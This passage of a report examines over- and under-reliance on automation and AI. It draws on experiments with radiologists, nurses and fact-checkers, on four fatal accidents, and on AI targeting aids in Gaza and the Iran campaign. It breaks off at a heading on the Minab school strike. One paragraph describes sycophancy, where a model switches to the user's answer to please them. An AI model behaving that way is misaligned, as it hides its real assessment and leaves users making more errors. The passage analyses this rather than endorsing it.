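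Ebinger and colleagues regard the recovery of trust as good calibration and suggest helping drivers regain it, so that they do not lose the benefits of automation for longer than necessary. But the recovery could equally be a return to overtrust. Nobody had told the drivers why the car swerved or that anyone had fixed it, and a car that has swerved into another lane twice in a few minutes may well do so again, even after ten smooth minutes.

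### Radiologists who see an AI's estimate

Doctors usually have more time than drivers to consider a recommendation, and they can compare it with their own reading. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. In one version of the experiment, they judged each patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would not remember their earlier answers.

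Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five specialists with at least ten years' experience. On this measure, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average accuracy, but seeing the AI's estimates did not, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. The AI's estimates improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

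Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The first is automation neglect, which means giving the AI's information too little weight. On its own, this would lose some of the AI's benefit but leave the radiologists no worse off than without it. The second error, which can make a diagnosis worse, is to treat the AI's estimate as independent of the radiologist's own reading when both come from the same X-ray.

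A simplified version of their model shows how. Bayes' rule says that independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds of disease:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times L_H \times L_{AI}^{\,w}$$

$L_H$ is how strongly the radiologist's own reading favours disease, $L_{AI}$ is the same for the AI's estimate, and $w$ is the weight the radiologist gives the AI. If the two are independent, $w$ should be 1, and a lower value is automation neglect. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7, so $L_H$ is about 3.9. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 30 percent. If it has detected nothing that the radiologist missed, the probability is still 30 percent. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice arrives at 62 percent, and may diagnose the disease even though both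 estimates were only 30 percent.

With a weight of 0.5, the answer would be 46 percent. In this example, giving the AI too little weight partly offsets double counting, so persuading radiologists to give it more could backfire if they still count the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since argued in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol that radiologists and AI should have clearly separate roles, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025).

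Hospital records suggest that doctors' use of AI changes with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, they rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged, but by the second year this had fallen to 12 percent. Some rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

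The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists learned that the software was usually right, or that they began checking it less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is evidence against serious harm but would not reveal occasional missed or unnecessary treatment. The mix of radiologists may also have changed. The number of scans rose by 16 percent while the monthly number per radiologist nearly doubled, so apparently fewer radiologists were reading these scans. If those who remained were the ones who liked the software, rejections would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind about it.

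The records also cannot show what each radiologist thought before seeing the software's answer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* reports that clinicians in Danish hospitals often make their own assessment before consulting the AI, to keep a sense that the decision is theirs. This habit would also let them record disagreements with the AI, and one radiology department encouraged its staff to note these down and discuss the patterns.

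### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

An average can hide large gains and losses that cancel out. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), written by the researchers, describes an experiment that examined gains and losses separately. 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant more concern for patients who turned out to need emergency attention than for those who did not.

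The participants performed 53 to 67 percent better than without help when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading. A loss of more than 100 percent means that they rated emergencies below other patients. If they rated emergencies 3 points above other patients without AI, the most correct predictions would widen the gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. The most misleading ones would shrink it to 0.1 points or reverse it, putting emergencies 0.6 points below other patients. Highlighting the relevant data in the patient's record did not significantly change the effect of the predictions.

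The misleading predictions did the most damage in cases that the nurses found easy on their own. The researchers report that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and argue that the AI changed how they thought about the patient. These figures come from the extremes of the AI's performance. At the middle of each range, the gains would outweigh the losses if misleading predictions made up less than about 36 percent of such cases. This calculation ignores how many patients might die from a missed emergency.

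Someone who always moves part of the way towards the AI's prediction can trust it too little in some cases and too much in others, so the nurses' apparent overtrust and the radiologists' apparent undertrust could come from the same habit. Suppose a nurse rates a patient's danger at 8, the AI's prediction corresponds to a 2, and the nurse settles on 5. The nurse has given the AI too little weight on average if it is usually right in such cases, but has still made a large error if it is wrong about this patient. Both groups lacked a way to tell when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

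### Fact-checkers and the confident AI

Moehring also worked on an experiment with members of the public, who had to say whether statements were true. In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each statement of being true. The researchers call this probability $x$, and call the share of statements that people then classify correctly $V(x)$. If $x$ is accurate, someone who always follows the AI will be right with probability:

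$$\max\{x,\ 1-x\}$$

At $x = 0.95$, for example, following the AI gives 95 percent accuracy. When $x$ was near 0 or 1, people scored significantly lower than they would have by following the AI, so they were overriding it when it was most likely to be right.

This was because the fact-checkers, unlike the radiologists, gave about the right weight to the AI but too much to their own view. Interviewed in Krass's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring suggests that radiologists have learned how reliable their own readings are because they make so many. Telling people how accurate an AI is might therefore help radiologists but do little for fact-checkers who overestimate themselves.

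Agarwal and colleagues used the first stage of the experiment to predict how five ways of dividing the work would perform, then tested them. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. In the best arrangement, which beat the AI working alone, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for those remaining statements barely improved performance.

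Showing the estimate was significantly better than hiding it when the rules required a person to make every decision, as they often do for the use of force. A simple signal with three levels (likely false, uncertain, likely true) did about as well as the exact number. Failure to combine information properly caused fewer mistakes than one might expect. The researchers estimated that it accounted for at least 7.7 percent of people's wrong answers, so many of the others may have come from simply not knowing the answer.

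### Do pairs beat the better partner?

These results fit the earlier findings of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI and reduce it when the AI was better. This is the pattern to expect if people cannot tell when to overrule the AI and when to defer to it.

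The experiments in that analysis predate the current generation of models, and better AI makes it harder for a person and an AI together to outperform the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in the fact-checking task. The best arrangement would still give some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

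The comparison with the better partner is also demanding. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis needs to know whether the doctor does better with the AI than without it, and that can be true even if the pair doesn't beat the better partner working alone. The fact-checkers did better with the AI than without it, but the radiologists on average did not.

### Judging an AI by its silliest mistakes

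To decide when to defer to an AI, people have to guess what it does well from the few successes and failures they have seen. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people do this through "human projection", assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. An AI therefore looks incompetent to them when it fails a question people find easy, and brilliant when it solves one people find hard.

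One experiment used 414 school mathematics problems to test whether people expect ChatGPT to struggle with the same problems as humans. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of them and people solved 67 percent on average, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the rest. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants' estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it fell by 3.2 points, about half as much as their estimate for another person fell. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail a problem that was easy for people than after seeing it fail a hard one.

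In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should attempt a problem and found out each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an average success rate of 72 percent. Yet after 60 choices, 34 percent of participants gave every problem to the AI when it had a name and a humanlike style, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

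The same habit can make people abandon a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about raising children. All the answers were equally useless, but some were easier to understand as human mistakes. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more natural misunderstanding than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75 percent further among parents who saw the stranger mistakes. When given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to articles, 39 percent of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of parents who saw the more humanlike mistakes.

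Dewey's answers were mostly very good, so the parents who turned away from it were probably wrong. Their reaction would be more reasonable in other settings, because a strange mistake may be a sign that the system fails in ways its users cannot foresee. But a person supervising the system can easily catch a ridiculous error and is more likely to miss a plausible one. An officer who sees a targeting aid label a bus as a tank may therefore lose too much trust in its other labels, or may be right to wonder what else it confuses.

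### Language models as advisers

A chatbot can advise on almost anything, but its users often have no record of its accuracy. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to in 30 situations. The students chose an adult in 35 percent of cases and an AI such as ChatGPT in 28 percent, and they preferred AI mainly for factual questions. Those who trusted people less were more likely to choose AI. The study is small and did not test whether anyone followed the advice, but it suggests that trust in AI may depend partly on how much people trust the human alternative.

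Accurate advice from a language model does not necessarily help either. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a model correctly identified 90 percent of false political headlines. Its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but human fact checks did. The 90 percent figure covers only false headlines, and a model that also doubted many true headlines could mislead readers about them.

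In all these experiments, the adviser gave its answer and stopped. A conversational model can argue its case when the user disagrees, which helps if its arguments are more convincing when it is right. If it argues equally well for right and wrong answers, it will just make people defer more often. Arguing can also make people less willing to compromise, as Matthews and colleagues' talkative robot did.

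A model can also switch to the user's answer to please the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This removes the warning that a disagreement provides. In the earlier example, the person is right 80 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent, and only about 3 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. They disagree on 26 of every 100 cases. If the machine switches to the person's answer in half of those, whoever is right, they will agree on 87 cases and be wrong on 11 of them, or 13 percent. If it always switches, they will agree on every case and be wrong 20 percent of the time, as often as the person alone.

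### Which results should hold for soldiers

The findings about attention probably apply to soldiers, since people in any profession can fall into waiting for a reliable machine to act. A crew supervising an air-defence system that has worked smoothly for weeks is in much the same position as the drivers on the test track. The crew may be worse off, because a driver can see a barrier directly, while a symbol on a radar screen may look the same whether it is right or wrong. Double counting should also carry over to soldiers wherever an operator and the software study the same image.

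Trust is less likely to recover in the same way. Drivers regained trust because they could watch the car holding its lane again. An officer who hears that a targeting aid contributed to a mistaken strike may have no similar way to see that it is now working, so distrust could last longer. If nobody discovers the mistake, it will not reduce trust.

Clinicians need time to judge a case before they consult the AI. Staff planning a strike for the next day could work the same way, but an air-defence crew with ten seconds may not form an opinion before the software's label appears. The crew would have to practise on recorded cases to learn how their own answers compare with the software's.

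Expertise may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Radiologists read scans every day, but in peacetime few soldiers regularly have to decide whether a real aircraft or person is hostile. They may therefore trust their own judgment too much, as the fact-checkers did, and telling them how accurate the AI is would then not be enough. Exercises that score soldiers' unaided answers would show whether they have this problem.

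## Accidents in which people and machines disagreed

Researchers cannot put real passengers at risk to test whether a crew will believe a person or a machine, but accident investigators can study such decisions afterwards because ships, aircraft and test cars record what their sensors detected. The four accidents below killed 365 people. Some writers cite them as warnings against trusting machines, others against ignoring them.

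### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and shows the crew each aircraft's position, course and speed. According to a common account, Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew ignored the identification.

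The official record, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), contradicts that account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, points out in it that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was the crew's job. Aegis did record that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a transponder code in Mode III, the mode airliners use. This fitted an airliner but did not prove that it was one, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and flew along commercial routes.

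The crew came to believe they were facing a descending F-14 fighter transmitting a military code. The mistake about the code began when the ship's identification supervisor selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The range setting on the supervisor's equipment did not move with the target, so for almost 90 seconds the equipment kept checking for transponder signals near the airport while the Airbus flew away. It picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the track. The ship's large screens then showed "F-14", and anyone who looked at them might not have known that a person had entered the label.

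The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The captain, Will Rogers, heard correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. One operator then began reporting that it was descending. Aegis recorded it climbing, from 11,230 feet when it was 16 miles away to 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship, and the operator's console would have shown the climb. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, suggested that the operator might have confused altitude with distance. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe.

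The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the report without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers mainly used the large screens, which could not show altitude.

Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time directing a battle with Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment to the floor. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings, probably because its pilots were not listening to the emergency frequency. Rogers had planned to fire when it was 20 miles away, but he let it come closer. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report that it was descending, he decided to fire.

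In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues use Aegis as an example of harm from bias against automation. The Vincennes crew did rely on one another more than on the recorded data, but there is no sign that anyone considered and rejected the system's altitude reading. The adviser did not check it, and Rogers usually left reading the consoles to others.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been flying towards the ship without answering.

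The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft and judged it differently. Some of the ship's operators took it for a regular airline flight, and the captain decided it was no threat. They had an easier task, because their ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot missile-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq on 2 April. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

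A British military board of inquiry found that the criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They covered many kinds of missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and the Tornado's descent towards its base fit the criteria. The Patriot crew also checked for a friendly transponder signal and got no reply, probably because of a fault on the aircraft.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the board, they were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognizing generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. Much of their battery's communications equipment had also not yet arrived from the United States, so they had no wider picture of the air traffic to compare with their own. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting would have seemed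 dangerous because they thought a missile was coming towards their radar.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people could not examine every target. In 2003, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken 1 sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real attacks.

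Kahn and colleagues see the army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. They argue that an organization builds such biases into its training and procedures. The Patriot crews' reliance on the software therefore tells us little about how trusting they were as individuals.

### The Überlingen collision, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two pilots collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board both aircraft. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates their manoeuvres, so that if one crew hears "climb" the other hears "descend". The timings below come from the official German investigation, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

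| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a TCAS warning about nearby traffic |
| 43 | A controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing; both crews begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing |
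| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A copilot sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots, with no official duties on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction then seemed to confirm this, but the controller did not know what the TCAS advisory was. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

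The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also directed the Boeing to descend. The TCAS advice would also have worked if both crews had followed it, so it makes little sense to call the controller's instruction wrong and the TCAS advice right.

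TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew did the opposite of what it advised. To prevent frequent reversals, its designers allowed this only under certain conditions, one of which was that the aircraft had already crossed altitudes and were more than 100 feet apart vertically. The conditions were not met at Überlingen, so TCAS kept advising the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

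The Tupolev's manual was unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control. It prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised with it in a simulator. At the time, Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights.

The controller was working alone at two screens because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was also trying to arrange another aircraft's landing. Technicians had turned off the main phone lines and the on-screen warning of converging aircraft. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to phone him. When the controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to the other screen.

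### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Every time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the operator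 heard a warning with 0.2 seconds left.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided Herzberg or at least reduced the force of the crash. They named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving.

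The operator had not formed a judgement about what was ahead, so the person and the machine hardly disagreed. This was an error of omission, and it raises the same question as crashes involving Tesla Autopilot: how long can someone keep watching a car that nearly always drives well? Even drivers who are watching the road can crash, as Victor and colleagues' test-track study showed.

### No single rule would have prevented all four

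The next table compares two simple rules, always trusting the machine and always trusting the human.

| | Time available | If people had trusted the machine | If people had trusted human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vincennes** | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Might have prevented it, though Aegis did not identify the aircraft | Would not have prevented it; the crew believed it was hostile |
| **Patriot** (Tornado) | About 1 minute | Would not have prevented it; the crew did trust the machine | Might have prevented it, but the crew had little other evidence |
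| **Überlingen** | 36 seconds after the TCAS advice | Would have prevented it if both crews had followed TCAS | Would probably have prevented it if the Boeing's crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed level |
| **Tempe** | 5.6 seconds after detection | Would not have prevented it; the software failed to brake in time | Would probably have prevented or softened it if the operator had been watching |

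The mistake was trusting the machine in the Patriot and Tempe cases and trusting the human on the Vincennes. At Überlingen, a rule to trust either the machine or the human could have worked if everyone had followed it. This is a good argument for settling in advance which source takes precedence, as the later rule that pilots must follow TCAS did. But the argument depends on TCAS giving both crews coordinated advice. A rule that Patriot crews must always follow the software would have made their mistakes more likely.

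Waiting longer would probably have saved the Tornado, and perhaps the Airbus, but it is not a general solution either, because it can be fatal when the threat is real. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes a fictional Aegis destroyer in the South China Sea that needs an operator's permission to fire. Its crew has less than five seconds between the alarm and the arrival of supersonic missiles, and the ship is lost. Rogers had in mind a real attack from the year before the Airbus was shot down, when an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark, which did not fire back.

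A second opinion might have helped in each case if someone had acted on it. On the Vincennes, an officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The Tupolev's copilot mentioned the TCAS advice twice. Both were right, but neither changed the decision. The Zurich controller, the Patriot crew and Uber's operator had no second person or outside source ready to correct them.

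### What carries over to machine learning

Aegis in 1988, TCAS in 2002 and Patriot in 2003 were conventional automation that worked largely by rules engineers had written. Only the fourth system, Uber's, relied on machine learning, which it used to recognize objects. The accidents are therefore better evidence of how people behave around machines than of how modern AI fails.

The human problems are likely to recur with AI. An officer who accepts a colleague's report without checking the console may do the same with an AI's summary. The "F-14" label on the Vincennes may be an even closer parallel, because AI systems that merge reports from people and sensors into one picture could make it hard to see that an apparently independent classification began as somebody's guess.

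Other problems may be harder to find and fix in a learned system. The BFU could list the conditions under which TCAS would reverse its advice, and the British board could point to the Patriot criteria that were too broad. Investigators can replay a recording through a neural network and see it give the wrong label, but there may be no single rule to correct. Retraining the network to avoid one mistake may introduce others.

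Machine learning was not responsible for everything that went wrong in Tempe. The one-second delay before braking and the loss of Herzberg's earlier positions came from design choices that a conventional program could also contain. Tests of the object classifier alone could have missed both.

A machine learning system trained on flight paths and transponder codes might also have helped the Vincennes by suggesting that the track was an airliner, which Aegis could not do. The crew would then have had advice to accept or reject, as they do in the popular version of the story. But they could not have relied on it completely, because an attacker could imitate an airliner's route and code.

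### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the important clues easier to see. Fogarty's team knew that the aircraft was an airliner and had days to compare the ship's data tapes with the testimony, while Rogers had to pick out the altitude from many other reports during a battle. Hindsight can make a mistake look careless even when most people in the same position would have made it.

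The outcome also affects what witnesses remember. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet shortly before or during the attack. At least one of these memories matched a real reading, but that reading came 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, investigators might have taken the witnesses' agreement as strong evidence that the aircraft had been diving.

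The first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe announced that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, flying more slowly than that and inside the corridor. Early reports of a strike or crash involving AI may be similarly unreliable if they come mainly from the people who made the decision.

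Official findings also depend on where investigators look for causes. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that the navy had feared Aegis would be blamed for the shooting, but leaked findings blamed its operators. Crowe concluded that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also recommended showing altitude information on the large screens. If a design makes a vital number easy to miss, human error is only part of the explanation. *Final Report*, a university re-analysis of the Überlingen collision, examined what had shaped the controller's dealings with the crews and with neighbouring control centres, as well as the crews' response to TCAS.

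The biggest limitation is that investigators mostly study failures. Suppose crews override a machine in 9,000 disagreements and are wrong in 90 of them. They defer to it in another 1,000 and are wrong in 50. If every mistake causes an accident, investigators will see 90 accidents from overriding and 50 from deferring. Overriding will look more dangerous, even though it is wrong only 1 percent of the time and deferring is wrong 5 percent. Nobody has counted the disagreements that ended well, so the four accidents cannot show which mistake is more common.

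According to the Vincennes investigation, US ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shooting. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. These figures help explain why the crew expected the worst of an aircraft that did not answer. They do not show how often crews misidentified an aircraft and then corrected themselves, or how often the system's data prompted the correction.

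Some serious failures never cause an accident. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system in the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. There was no crash to investigate, and the authorities trusted the system despite substantial evidence against it. Military AI could cause harm that is just as hard to notice, for example if it wrongly labels people as fighters and nobody checks who they were after a strike.

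## How armed forces have used AI targeting aids in practice

Several armed forces now use AI to propose targets in war, on a scale that no experiment has reproduced. They publish little about how their staff treat the proposals, so most of what is publicly known comes from officials' speeches, anonymous officers and inquiries into strikes that went wrong. These sources contain more information about what the software does than about whether people trust it too much.

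### From sensor to strike

Several people usually work on a target before anyone attacks it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists stages that include identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving a target, and notes that decision support could be used at each. The order varies between armed forces, but a typical sequence looks like this.

| Stage | What the software may do | What a person can dispute |
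|---|---|---|
| Collection | Pool images, radar signals and intercepted messages | Whether the data are complete and up to date |
| Identification | Mark an object or person as a possible target | Whether the label is right |
| Nomination | Add the target to a list and rank it | Whether it belongs on the list |
| Planning | Suggest a unit, a weapon and a time | Whether another plan would put fewer civilians at risk |
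| Review | Estimate the damage | Whether the strike is lawful and wise |
| Approval | Present the finished plan on a screen | Whether to attack at all |
| Attack | Track the target | Whether the scene still matches the plan |
| Assessment | Sort damage reports and suggest new targets | Whether the attack hit what it should have |

Some of these disputes have a correct answer, such as whether an image shows a rocket launcher, but others do not. In Britain, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should, according to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026).

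People at later stages depend heavily on the work done earlier. An analyst can judge a satellite image before seeing the software's label, but a commander sees a named target with coordinates, a weapon and a damage estimate, and often has no independent view to compare with it. A wrong label can therefore pass through several approvals without anyone disagreeing.

The time available to review a target also varies. Staff choose deliberate targets, such as bases and bridges, well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US reviewers normally look at these targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Staff may have only minutes to review a moving vehicle, and the article reports that the US military's AI is mostly designed to help with unknown or moving targets.

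### Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military used two targeting aids in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates how likely individual people are to belong to an armed group. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) classifies both as decision support systems because people make the final decision.

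Much of the public account of Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent of them correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the data behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups have no female fighters.

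If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Checking a target's sex would catch only the women among them. It would miss a policeman whose phone use resembled a fighter's, or a man who shared a fighter's name and nickname, and the officers described both kinds of mistake.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine independently whether each target met the legal definition. This conflicts with the six officers' account, and outsiders have no logs to check either version against. The officers may not be typical of everyone who used the system, but the military's rule does not show that analysts examined each target independently, or how long they took.

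Later reporting gave more weight to the limits commanders set. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The newspaper found that in earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk five and rarely ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

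Changing the limit on expected civilian deaths can matter more than anyone's trust in software. Suppose a system proposes 400 targets, ten for each number of expected civilian deaths from 0 to 39. A limit of 5 per strike permits 60 strikes, with 150 expected civilian deaths in total. A limit of 20 permits 210 strikes, with 2,100 expected deaths. The software and the officers' trust in it are the same in both cases. AI still contributes, because a high limit leads to more strikes if the system keeps finding targets within it.

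### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The main US targeting aid is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. An official at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said machine learning had helped identify them. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, describes this as the first time the US military had publicly credited Maven for particular strikes.

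By 2026 Maven covered most of the stages in the table. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and communications into one picture, then suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon. Users can choose a target and a plan of attack by clicking on a screen. Since late 2024 Maven has also included a language model, at first Anthropic's Claude. Klare says the model helps to generate and rank lists of targets, whereas Albergotti says it scans and summarizes documents.

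The US campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's article cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House later counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The first day's figure works out at one target every 86 seconds, but we can't tell from the pace of strikes how long anyone spent on a decision. Staff can review many targets at the same time, and Central Command had maintained a list of Iranian targets for years. If each target needed 30 minutes of checking, 1,000 would take 500 hours, which 63 people could complete in an eight-hour shift.

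Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. If there were two possible labels and errors were independent, the 60 and 84 percent rates would mean that analysts were right in 78 percent of their disagreements with the software. Maven may have improved since then, but a user would need newer figures to know.

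Users may also have to relearn when to trust a system after one of its components changes. Klare reports that the US military barred Anthropic after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. An officer who had learned when to doubt Maven's summaries under one model could not assume that the next would fail in the same cases. The Pentagon nevertheless plans to rely on Maven for a long time. It promised the system stable funding in a memo described in Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and every regional US command already uses it.

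### The strike on the school in Minab

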